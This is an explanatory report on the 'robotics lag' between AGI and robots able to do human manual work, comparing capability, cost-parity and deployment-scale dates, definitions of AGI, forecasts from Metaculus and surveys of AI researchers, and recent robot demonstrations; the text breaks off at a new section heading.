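# The robotics lag after AGI, measured by capability, cost parity and deployment scale

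## What the robotics lag is and its three end points

The robotics lag is the time between the arrival of AI that can do people's office work and the arrival of robots that can do their manual work. During that time, software could draw up contracts, design buildings and plan deliveries, while people would still lay pipe and carry boxes. Published estimates of the lag range from a few years to several decades, partly because forecasters disagree about robots and partly because they measure to different end points. Some measure to the first robot that can do the work, some to the first robot that does it for less than a worker costs, and some to the point where there are enough robots to change the economy.

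The robotics lag starts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do essentially all work a person could do remotely. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about automating physical labor, uses the same starting point. Some other definitions of AGI include robots, so part of the lag would fall before AGI under those definitions.

### Why manual work may come later

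A trained AI model is a file, and its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. In October 2025 Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* made a rough estimate for one company. Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, divided the amount of text OpenAI's models could generate in a day by the amount that corresponds to one person's working day. The result was about 7 million workers, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million, counting only tasks that AI could already do. A year later Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gave a broader estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models. Chips, like robots, have to be manufactured, which limits how many copies can run, but the chips that run this year's model can usually run next year's better one.

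Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that production would trail even if robots' abilities jumped overnight, because each robot needs physical components, a factory and (at least at first) human workers to assemble it. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, millions of copies of a powerful AI system could run as soon as its training ended, while the first million perfect humanoid robots would take years to build.

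Besides manufacturing, the other reason to expect a lag is that robots may be slower to acquire skills. Forethought argues that cognitive tasks, especially those in AI research, cover a narrower range than physical ones, leave far more written records to train on, and avoid the practical difficulties of working in the physical world. Inference Magazine's *“And then we get the robots”* adds that testing is harder in robotics. A researcher can check a new language model inside a computer, but has to try out a new robot controller on real machines, which are slow and sometimes break things. The article also questions whether better software would be enough, since a human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors and one hand from the Chinese robot maker Unitree has only 94 tactile sensors.

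Some sources dispute this second half. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* argues that an AI able to do all remote work would already need real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and could learn to run a robot much as a person learns to run a crane. A reader of the Inference Magazine article similarly replied that people become competent with an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours. *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)* (2024) goes further and expects AGI without a body and AGI in robots at roughly the same time, assuming that both pose the same engineering and infrastructure problems. If that is right, the first capable robot could arrive almost as soon as AGI does, but there would still be a wait for a hundred million of them because the robot bodies would have to be built.

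### The three dates

The capability date is when it first becomes technically possible for robots to do a stated range of human physical tasks at a stated reliability, whatever the cost. An AI must control the robots, because teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, shows only that the robot's body can do the tasks.

The choice of task and the required success rate can each move the date a long way. Robots will fold laundry before they can do everything a plumber does, and they will reach 99% success before 99.99%. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the technology journalist Lee tells the AI researcher Cotra that Waymo's driverless-car software already handled 99% of cases correctly ten years earlier, but that the time it would need to reach 99.99% turned out to be very hard to predict.

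The cost-parity date is when robots do those same tasks for less than the full cost of a human worker at a stated wage. It tells an employer when to buy. The full cost of a worker includes payroll taxes and benefits as well as pay, and the full cost of a robot includes repairs, electricity and computing as well as the purchase price. Speed matters as well, so the fair unit is the human-equivalent hour, meaning the robot time needed to produce what a person produces in one hour:

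cost per human-equivalent hour = robot's cost per hour × robot hours needed to match one human hour

A hypothetical robot that costs $12 an hour to own and run and works at half a person's speed costs $24 per human-equivalent hour. That is cheaper than an American worker who costs the employer $30 an hour, but four times as expensive as a worker elsewhere who costs $6, so the robot is past cost parity in one country and well short of it in another at the same time.

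A machine may be able to do a job but cost more than a firm would pay. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap for computer vision, software that interprets images. It covers 420 tasks in the US economy that such software could help with, and estimates how much of each a cost-minimizing firm would automate. The last few points of accuracy are disproportionately expensive, so the cheapest choice was often to automate part of a task and keep a person for the rest. For firms building systems for their own use, automation was worthwhile for only about 11% of the visual work, measured by pay. The share rose sharply when one system could serve every firm with the same task. The 11% figure should not be applied to robots, because the paper distinguishes its model from older ones based on robotics, where physical ability is the constraint.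 But the general finding, that firms may want to automate only a small part of what they could, seems likely to hold for machines with much higher hardware costs.

The deployment-scale date, which is the one that matters for output and employment, is when enough working robots exist to pass a stated economic threshold. The threshold can be a count, such as 100 million robots in use, or robots' share of all physical work. A share is more informative but harder to calculate, because a robot that works through the night may replace more than one person and a slow one may replace less than one.

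Lee's account of Starship, a company that makes sidewalk delivery robots, shows that a robot can work well and still not be widely deployed years later. The robots worked well when he saw them at George Mason University, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. Lee was unsure why, and guessed that the cause was some mix of reliability engineering, repairs, human labor for upkeep and thin margins.

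Each date gives its own lag:

- capability lag = capability date − AGI date
- cost-parity lag = cost-parity date − AGI date
- deployment lag = deployment-scale date − AGI date

A lag can be negative, as the capability lag would be if robots could do the stated tasks before AI could do all remote work.

People may confuse the dates even when the wording is careful. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For individual tasks, they used something close to a capability date, counting a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose, get a machine to do it within a year. For human work as a whole, they added cost and asked when machines could do everything "better and more cheaply" than people. They asked some respondents about all tasks and others about all occupations, and told both groups to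 consider feasibility, not adoption. The date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of this happening was more than sixty years later for occupations than for tasks.

Grace and colleagues do not know why. One possibility they suggest is that respondents pictured physical work only when the question mentioned occupations. Another is that some respondents estimated when adoption would happen, despite the instruction, which would make their answers deployment-scale dates. The order of the questions also differed, so the survey cannot show which explanation is right.

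### Production rate and stock

Forecasts of robot numbers come in two forms that are easy to confuse. The production rate is the number of robots built per year. The stock is the number in working order at a given moment, and it is the stock that does the work. The two are linked:

stock at year's end = stock a year earlier + robots added − robots retired

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reported in September 2026 that the world's stock of industrial robots, mostly programmable arms in factories, had reached 5 million in 2025, and that factories had installed more than 600,000 that year. The stock grew by roughly 400,000, or 9%, which implies that about 200,000 of the new robots replaced old ones leaving service.

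Most of those 5 million robots are estimated from installation figures. According to *World Robotics 2025*, the federation's statistical yearbook (Müller, 2025), the IFR adds up the last twelve years of installations for every country except Japan, whose robot association reports its own figure. This method assumes that a robot works for twelve years and then stops. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that fifteen years might be more accurate, while Müller expects low-cost robots to last less than five. If production levelled off at 600,000 robots a year, the stock would eventually settle at 7.2 million with a twelve-year life, but at 3 million with a five-year life.

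Sales figures can also mislead because a robot that has left the factory may still be in transit, in a warehouse or awaiting integration. Even a robot that has a buyer may do no useful work. Denain and Rivière note that most current purchases of humanoids are for research or marketing. Robot density, the usual measure of how far robots have spread, avoids part of this problem because it is based on the stock of robots instead of sales. *Tracking the Rise of Robots* gives the IFR's definition of robot density as the operational stock per 10,000 persons employed. The IFR's latest global average is 152.

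### An invented timeline

The following timeline is a made-up example, not a forecast. AGI arrives in year 0. Robots can do most manual jobs in year 2 and do them for less than US workers cost in year 4. Factories build half a million robots in year 4 and double their output every year after that. To keep the sums simple, no robot wears out and the few built before year 4 do not count.

| Year | Event | Built that year | In use at year's end |
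|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AGI | – | – |
| 2 | Capability date | – | – |
| 4 | Cost-parity date (US wages) | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
| 7 | | 4 million | 7.5 million |
| 9 | | 16 million | 31.5 million |
| 10 | | 32 million | 63.5 million |
| 11 | Deployment-scale date (100 million in use) | 64 million | 127.5 million |

In this scenario, the robotics lag is 2 years if measured to capability, 4 years if measured to cost parity, and 11 years if measured to deployment scale. An engineer, a factory owner and a labor minister could each give a different one of these answers and still agree about every event in the table. The lag also depends on how each end point is defined. If deployment scale means 10 million robots built per year instead of 100 million in use, the lag is 9 years. An employer in a country with much lower wages might not reach cost parity until year 7 or 8.

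Robots' service life matters less during rapid growth than it does for today's industrial arms, because most robots in use are new while output doubles annually. In the table's scenario, if each robot lasted only two years, the stock at the end of year 11 would be 96 million, and the deployment-scale date would come only one year later.

### Counting from AGI or from capable robots

Forecasts also differ in where they start. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* counts from AGI. It supposes that AGI arrived tomorrow and considers two delays, one from not knowing which machines to build and one from not having enough of them. Denain and Rivière start later, with robots that can already do most manual tasks, and estimate how fast factories could turn them out. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, likewise begins once robots can handle many physical jobs. Whatever time it takes to get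 capable robots is missing from a forecast of this kind, so its figure is not a robotics lag until someone adds that time back:

deployment lag = capability lag + time from capability to deployment scale

In the invented timeline, a forecaster counting from capable robots would say "9 years" and one counting from AGI would say "11 years" for the same date. A reader who thought the 9 years started at AGI would expect 100 million robots in year 9, when there are fewer than a third as many.

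Real forecasts are harder to add together, because the length of the later stretch depends on what else exists by then. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly set aside robots that help to build robots. Todd expects advanced AI to speed the work up. If AGI came first, as the idea of a robotics lag assumes, it could design the factories and manage the suppliers, so a forecast that leaves out that help may be too long. Cotra and Lee use a different starting point, the day of their conversation, so converting their dates into lags requires a separate guess about when AGI arrives.

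## Which definition of AGI the lag is counted from

The robotics lag is the robot date minus the AGI date, so a three-year shift in either date changes the lag by three years. The AGI date is easy to shift without noticing, because people use "AGI" for anything from a 2023 chatbot to machines that could do every human job more cheaply than people.

### Definitions with and without bodies

So far, this report has used AGI to mean AI that can do essentially all remote work, which excludes physical work. Wikipedia's definition, which Cotra quotes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, also excludes it by covering "virtually all cognitive tasks." The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a more exact definition, written for a panel of AI specialists and forecasters with strong track records. It defines AGI as a commercial system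 that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost up to five times as much as the human labor and still qualify.

Under a definition of this kind, AGI can arrive before any of the robot work is finished, so the lag includes all of that work. The cost allowance could also delay cost parity. If an hour of controlling a robot took as much computing as an hour of office work, the computing alone would cost five times a worker's wage for a system at the top of the allowance. Cost parity would then require cheaper computing as well as cheaper machines.

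OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves open whether manual work counts and how to measure "most". If 60% of a country's wages go to work that people could do remotely, software alone could meet the definition, but if the share is 40%, meeting it would require robots. Counting hours instead of wages could also change the result, since office work often pays more per hour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses a similar phrase, "most economically valuable work at or above human level", which can be read in the same two ways.

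Loose wording also lets people disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. Around the end of 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically was AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed, arguing that the model still could not do some useful cognitive jobs, such as managing a profitable vending machine. Andy Matuschak had already called GPT-4, released in 2023, "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", because it matched or beat a well-educated teenager on most short intellectual tasks. Anyone who accepts that description has to count the lag from 2023.

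Other definitions of AGI include robots, which makes part of the lag zero by definition. If AGI must be able to do every manual task, the capability lag cannot be positive. If it must also do them for less than a worker costs, the cost-parity lag disappears too, leaving only the wait for large numbers of robots. Cotra's preferred milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, removes some of that wait as well. Such a population includes the AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots they would need to keep copying themselves if every human died. The robots would have to be already at work or quick to put to work, not just possible to build. Cotra thinks such a population is more likely than not to exist by early 2036.

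Even small changes to a definition can matter when the event seems close. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that for someone whose forecast is a few years out, changing the definition of powerful AI "can easily double or triple your median forecast". Cotra's own example is the full automation of AI research. Cotra had defined it as the point where the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace, and concedes that the 25% is arbitrary. (The post goes on to set out six finer milestones.)

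A definition of AGI that takes longer to meet shortens the lag, even if the forecast for robots stays the same. If capable robots are ten years away and one definition puts AGI two years away, the lag is eight years. A definition that doubles the wait for AGI to four years cuts the lag to six, and one that triples the wait to six years cuts the lag to four.

### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has two long-running AGI questions whose forecasts at first appear to measure the robotics lag. One is about the first "weakly general" AI and the other is about the first "general" AI. Only the second question includes a robot test. In July 2026 the median forecasts were September 3, 2027 for weakly general AI and November 8, 2030 for general AI, a gap of 38 months. Forecasts varied widely, with the middle half running from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly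 general AI and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI.

Each question has four tests, and a single system must pass all four. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the tests for weakly general AI, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a copy of the tests for the other question.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test (passing for human in conversation) at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
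| Knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, short questions that take everyday knowledge to answer | 90% on average across a large set of exam-style questions in many subjects |
| Technical skill | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages | A programming test that scores the first answer |
| Remaining test | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a model car |

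The car is a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 or equivalent. The software gets suitable robot hardware and instructions that a person could read, and must assemble the car on its own. One satisfactory demonstration is enough. According to the part of the criteria that Matuschak quotes, the system must also be integrated enough to report its progress and identify objects as it builds. The assembly demands fine handwork, but it is a single tabletop task. A robot that passed might be unable to carry a mattress downstairs, and one success is little evidence of reliability.

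So the 38 months could at best measure the lag to a single robot skill, but they don't, because the other tests differ too. General AI arrives only when one system has passed all four of its tests. If the last one passed is the two-hour conversation, a robot might have built the car years earlier. But a robot must pass the car test by the time a single system passes all four, so forecasters whose median for general AI is November 2030 should give the car at least an even chance by then. Metaculus's separate questions on robot tasks are a better guide to when robots will manage particular jobs.

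The September 2027 date at the other end of the gap is no better. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four weak tests as met by February 2026, each by a different model. Only the Atari game was left. If that is right, the date largely reflects when someone will get a single system to finish the game under the stated conditions and pass the other three tests as well. That could happen long before or long after AI can do all remote work.

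The general AI date has also moved quickly. The question's own page, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), gave a median of June 2033 around late October 2025. The median was September 2032 by March 2026 and November 2030 by July. The lag from that median to a fixed robot date would have grown by two years and seven months in about nine months.

### Why medians do not subtract

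Even if the two questions differed only in the robot test, subtracting one median from the other would not necessarily give the median lag. Each median is the date with half the probability on either side, and the two dates can come from different possible futures. Their difference may then be a lag that does not occur in any of them.

Take two invented forecasters, each of whom considers three futures equally likely.

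| | First forecaster: AGI | Robots | Lag | Second forecaster: AGI | Robots | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| Future B | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year | 2030 | 2040 | 10 years |
| Future C | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year | 2036 | 2037 | 1 year |
| Median | 2030 | 2037 | 1 year | 2030 | 2037 | 10 years |

The first forecaster's median lag is one year and the second's is ten, but both would publish the same two medians, 2030 for AGI and 2037 for robots. Subtracting those medians gives a lag of seven years, which neither forecaster thinks is possible.

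The first forecaster's pattern is plausible. If AGI comes very soon, robot hardware may not be ready for it, whereas a later arrival would give engineers more time to improve the hardware without AGI. Subtraction would work if the lag were the same length in every scenario, but then there would be little to forecast.

The average lag does equal the difference between a forecaster's average dates, which is four years for the first forecaster and seven for the second. But a small chance that something takes centuries can change an average a great deal, and a chance that it never happens leaves the average undefined. Asking forecasters for the lag itself is safer.

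Metaculus asks directly about the gap between a different pair of events, weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The median answer is 28 months, and the middle half of answers runs from about 8 to 117. That median is ten months shorter than the gap between the separate medians for weakly general and general AI, although one might expect superintelligence to take longer to reach than a system that can hold a conversation and build a model car. Subtracting medians may have caused the mismatch, but the three questions were also answered by different groups of forecasters, who may hold different views. Only 357 people had answered the direct question, against about 1,800 and 1,900 for the other two.

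### What AI researchers forecast

The survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues is another common source of AGI dates, and its questions about all tasks and all occupations both include physical work. The first is about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second is about "full automation of labor", which is defined in nearly the same words but for occupations. In both questions, Grace and colleagues tell respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

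This wording combines capability with cost. A robot plumber that did perfect work for $500 an hour would pass a pure capability test but fail this one. The wording does not require deployment, because a machine that engineers could build would count even if no factory had built it. The date it defines is closest to a cost-parity date for all human work. However, the survey does not specify a wage, so a respondent could have had Swiss or Bangladeshi workers in mind, and "better" is a stricter requirement than matching a person at lower cost.

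HLMI covers all tasks, not only intellectual ones, as Zvi stresses in *AI Impacts Survey*, though readers often take it for a purely mental milestone. Some respondents had to give dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople before they answered about full automation, which would have made the physical tasks hard to miss. A robotics lag counted from HLMI therefore has no capability or cost-parity component, and adding several years for robots to the HLMI date counts that time twice.

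In the newest published answers, from October 2023, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They gave full automation of labor a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The 50% dates for HLMI were 2061 in the 2016 wave and 2060 in the 2022 wave, and those for full automation were 2136 and 2164. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, describes a further wave from 2024 whose results were still to come. AI has changed a great deal in the three years since the published answers were collected.

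The 50% dates are also less certain than a single year suggests. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's pairs and averaged the curves, which gave a curve for HLMI that crosses 50% in 2047. The answers put HLMI 17 years away when respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when they were given years and asked for probabilities. This is the kind of doubling Cotra warns about, but here both estimates used the same definition of HLMI.

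HLMI and full automation, as the survey words them, both require robots, so the 69 years between them are not a robotics lag. Different people also answered the two questions, so no respondent estimated the gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis from AI Impacts, recommends combining the two sets of answers, with moderate confidence that this is an improvement.

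Secondhand accounts have further confused the survey's definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, which contradicts the survey's instruction about feasibility. The World Economic Forum's *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task* presented the 2016 wave as a forecast about robots and gave the date for all tasks as 2051, not the survey's 2061.

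HLMI has no fixed meaning either. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines it as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, and the median forecast is 2030. That is 17 years before the AI researchers' date for HLMI. The definition probably explains only part of the gap, because the respondents also differed, but a reader couldn't tell from the label alone that the definitions differ.

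### One robot date and three starting events

To see what the choice of starting event does on its own, suppose that Cotra's self-sufficient AI population arrives at the start of 2036, and hold that date fixed as the robotics milestone. Suppose also that each starting event happens on the date in the table. (Treating the dates as medians would bring back the subtraction error.)

The first date comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, so its even-odds date is roughly the start of 2028. Of the three events forecast, this is the closest to AGI defined as AI that can do all remote work. The last date is the median forecast that the Forecasting Research Institute obtained from AI experts in April and May 2026.

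| Starting event | Date | Robots in the definition? | Lag to the start of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can automate all white-collar work (Lifland and colleagues) | Start of 2028 | No | 8 years |
| General AI (Metaculus) | November 2030 | One assembly task | About 5 years |
| AGI for non-physical work (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050 | No | −14 years |

The first two rows differ by three years, partly because the definition of general AI already includes some robot work. Someone who agreed with Ball about Claude Opus 4.5 would count the lag from late 2025 and get about ten years to the same robots.

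Taken literally, the negative lag describes a world where machines run mines, power stations and chip factories without people for 14 years before AI can do office work well. That is very hard to picture, since running those industries involves a lot of office work. The figure mostly reflects that the panel's experts expect much slower progress in AI than Cotra does, and someone who shares their view of AGI would probably expect the robots later too. The panel's question also differs in form, because it concerns the year when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. The 2050 median applies only if that happens before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely.

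Taking both starting dates from Metaculus removes some of this disagreement between forecasters. The lag to the start of 2036 is eight years and four months when counted from its date for weakly general AI, and five years and two months when counted from its date for general AI.

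## When robots can do human physical work

The choice of robot milestone can change the lag as much as the choice of AGI definition. A forecaster could use towel folding as the test, which robots already do for paying customers, or assembling a flat-pack dressing table, which no robot can do. Even for a single job, the capability date depends on how often the robot must succeed, how fast it must work, whether it must handle new objects and places, and how much human help it can have.

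### How each requirement moves the date

Whether robots can already fold laundry depends on the items. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes a robot from DYNA Robotics that folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with a 99% acceptance rate for quality, so the capability date for folding towels has passed. For clothes, Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose robot software, reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans.

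DYNA's clients also supply uniform towels and napkins, but a household robot would need transfer, the ability to do a learned task with new objects or in new places without retraining. Physical Intelligence has shown some transfer by having a robot fold 50 unfamiliar items in a home new to it.

Even leaving cost aside, speed matters more for some jobs than others. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people. A robot can fold laundry slowly while its owner is out, but one that takes five times as long to cook a meal may burn the food.

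With remote human help, a robot could be doing a household's chores well before it could do them alone. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that 1X is taking orders for a home robot called NEO, and that owners will be able to schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks.

Reliability is the hardest requirement to check. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes. It will finish the job only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). To finish 99% of jobs, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

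High reliability also takes a long time to demonstrate. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports a claim by the Chinese company PIABOT Robotics that its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at an electronics manufacturer. If the tasks were independent and equally hard, that run would support a claim of about 99.87% reliability with 95% confidence. Demonstrating 99.99% reliability with the same confidence would take about 30,000 tasks in a row without an error. The G2 could complete that many in about 13 eight-hour shifts, but a robot whose task is to build a house would have to build about 30,000 houses.

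### Epoch AI's assessment of 14 tasks

Rivière and Denain assessed robots on 14 tasks for Epoch AI in February 2026. They excluded robots that follow a script or have a human operator, which rules out most industrial robots now in use. They gave the robot that did each task best one of five ratings.

| Level | What robots have shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals |
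| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects precisely; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required skills, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sort packages on a conveyor belt; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real-world use in a limited area or role | Transport a person through a building; deliver food |
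| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Pick and place varied items; navigate underwater |

All three navigation tasks reached at least the pilot level. Of the eleven tasks that involve handling objects, only warehouse picking did. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation requires less precision, since a robot can be 10 centimeters off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

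Roboticists have put the reliability of robots at warehouse picking at over 99%, and possibly 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, handles items as different as books and bags of candy at close to human speed, and requests human help in the rare cases it can't manage. The setting helps a great deal, because Amazon can design the workspace around the robot, which works in an area without people and hardly moves from its spot.

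There is much weaker evidence that robots can sort packages on a conveyor belt, a seemingly similar job. A humanoid from the California company Figure sorted packages for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95%, at about a quarter of a worker's speed. It turned boxes to expose their barcodes and flattened plastic packages so a scanner could read them, but Figure did not test other types of package.

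Furniture assembly is even further behind. In the closest demonstration, a robot from the University of California, Berkeley, held wooden planks in position while a person drove all the screws. The robot could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles for it to grip.

Some of the low ratings reflect a demanding definition of the task. Robots have grilled meat and made peanut butter sandwiches, but Rivière and Denain's cooking task also requires a robot to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no one has attempted. Without that requirement, cooking might have been rated one level higher. Taking out the trash is different because no robot has done all the parts. Tesla's Optimus has dropped a bag into an outdoor bin, and a one-armed robot from Loki Robotics has carried one out of a building by elevator, but neither has removed a bag from an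 indoor bin or tied it shut.

Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck. In most of the demonstrations they reviewed, a company had trained the robot for a particular task in a particular place, and they advise against assuming that the skill carries over to other tasks or places unless someone has shown it.

The top level requires proven economic value, so the levels don't measure capability alone. A robot could pass a capability test and stay at "validated in lab" for years because it cost too much. The ratings are also based on many different machines, so a forecast of when robots can do all 14 tasks could mean a different robot for each task or one robot that does them all, which would presumably come later.

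### Newer tests in homes and factories

In September 2026, Figure tested transfer on a larger scale by renting 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and having its humanoids tidy the living room, make the bed and fold towels. The robots had trained on these tasks, but not in these homes or with these objects. According to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, tidying meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys, partial success earned no credit, and a trial failed if a person had to step in even once for safety.

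Figure's robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Folding four towels took more than five minutes, according to a second 凤凰网 report, *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

This is better evidence of transfer than most of what Epoch AI had in February, though it comes from the company selling the robot. The robot is still far from reliable enough to be useful. Rivière and Denain suggest that a household robot would need to succeed at laundry and cleaning more than 90% of the time to open a large consumer market.

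The result also looks very different from the one in Stanford's AI Index. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported in April that, according to the index, robots failed about 88% of household tasks. Figure chose three tasks and trained its robots for them, so the two numbers come from different tests and probably don't show that success rates rose from 12% to 56% in five months.

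Factory robots are doing better because their jobs are narrower. On a line that makes seat-belt parts, a worker usually takes about 18 seconds to tap a hole, and a G2 robot has done it in as little as 12.9. Aitu, a Chinese company that makes sewing robots, claims its robots succeed 97% of the time at separating pieces of fabric, a delicate job because too much force distorts the cloth. But that figure covers a single type of product and fabric, and Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that the robots still can't run a whole production flow without people.

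BMW's 2025 pilot in South Carolina had similar limits. According to Salvador, a Figure humanoid moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding over about 1,250 hours, roughly one every 50 seconds. BMW put up extra safety barriers and partitions for the robot.

The capability date has arguably passed for some single tasks at a fixed workstation, but not for the same kind of handling in an unfamiliar home.

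### What Metaculus forecasters expect

Two Metaculus questions cover much broader jobs. In June 2026, forecasters expected commercially available robots to be able to build a PC on their own by August 13, 2030 (*When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*). On a question written by the forecaster exmateriae, the early December 2026 estimate for general-purpose robots that can build a small house on their own was August 2032.

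Only 19 people had forecast the PC date and 16 the house date, so a few new forecasters with different views could move either date a long way. The order seems reasonable, because building a PC is delicate but is done on a table with standard parts, while building a house involves heavy materials, several trades and an outdoor site. Still, the PC date implies a lot of progress. When Epoch AI assessed the cabling alone, no robot had attempted it inside a PC case, where there is little room and the robot can't see well. In easier settings, one lab robot had plugged in four types of connector without a failure, at 27 seconds each.

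Forecasters expect robots to pass a looser test sooner. A Metaculus forecast from 112 people gives a 74% chance that a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video will cost less than $20,000 before 2030. The price limit makes this test harder to pass, but a robot can learn new tasks from video without being able to build a PC.

If AI could automate all white-collar work by the start of 2028, as in the earlier example, the capability lag would be about two years and seven months to the PC and four years and seven months to the house. These figures treat the forecasts as fixed dates, which avoids the problem of subtracting medians. The forecasts don't show how much of the progress would depend on AGI. Some forecasters may expect AGI to arrive first and solve the remaining problems, while others may expect roboticists to solve them without it.

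### Would AGI know how to control a robot?

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AGI would provide most of the capability robots need to do human physical work. In this view, an AI that can do all remote work already has the skills to control machines, and existing machines can already do skilled physical work when controlled well. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, also finds that only about a third of tasks in the industries needed to build more robots require movement and manual dexterity. If this is right, the capability lag could be short.

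The claim about control depends on the variety of remote work. For example, mechanical engineers have to predict how objects will behave, and animators have to understand how bodies move. One reason to doubt this is that a robot that has started to drop a glass can't stop to think, as an animator can.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, tested how far language models' abilities carry over to robots. The researchers gave several models control of simulated robots and a real four-legged one. In some tests the model chose each movement. In others it wrote a control program, trained a controller, or instructed one that someone else had already trained.

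The models did badly when they controlled movements directly. On kitchen tasks with a robot arm, such as putting a plate on the stove, they succeeded 0% to 5.5% of the time. None got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position. The researchers also paused the simulation while the models computed their next action. Controlling a legged robot in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, and the models made one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is at least 200 times too slow.

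They did much better when they supervised a trained controller that turned camera images and instructions into arm movements. The combination still usually did worse than the controller alone, but with the best models it did only slightly worse, and those models helped overall on tasks the controller couldn't do by itself.

These models were not AGI, and stronger ones have come out since, so the results don't refute Binder. They show that a model can be good at office tasks and still be poor at moving a robot's joints. The most promising way around this is for the AI to build a controller instead of moving the joints itself. Several models wrote programs that kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the researchers were testing for.

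Writing and training controllers is mostly remote work, so AGI should be able to do it as well as human roboticists can. But human roboticists have not yet built a controller with general dexterity, so matching them isn't enough to support Binder's conclusion. Millions of copies of the AGI working on the problem might solve it quickly, or AGI might learn to operate a robot as people do, becoming passable within hours.

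How quickly AGI learns matters because training data for robots is scarce. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* compares language models trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with robot datasets of at most about a million episodes, each a record of one task. Simulation is cheaper but often fails to reproduce the real world's complexity. If AGI learned as today's models do, people or robots would first need to collect far more data, but the shortage would hardly affect a system that could learn to operate a new machine in hours.

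Companies are already trying to close the gap. Figure says its dataset of human behavior grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, according to 华尔街见闻. That is equivalent to about 2,100 people recording themselves around the clock.

### Whether existing bodies are good enough

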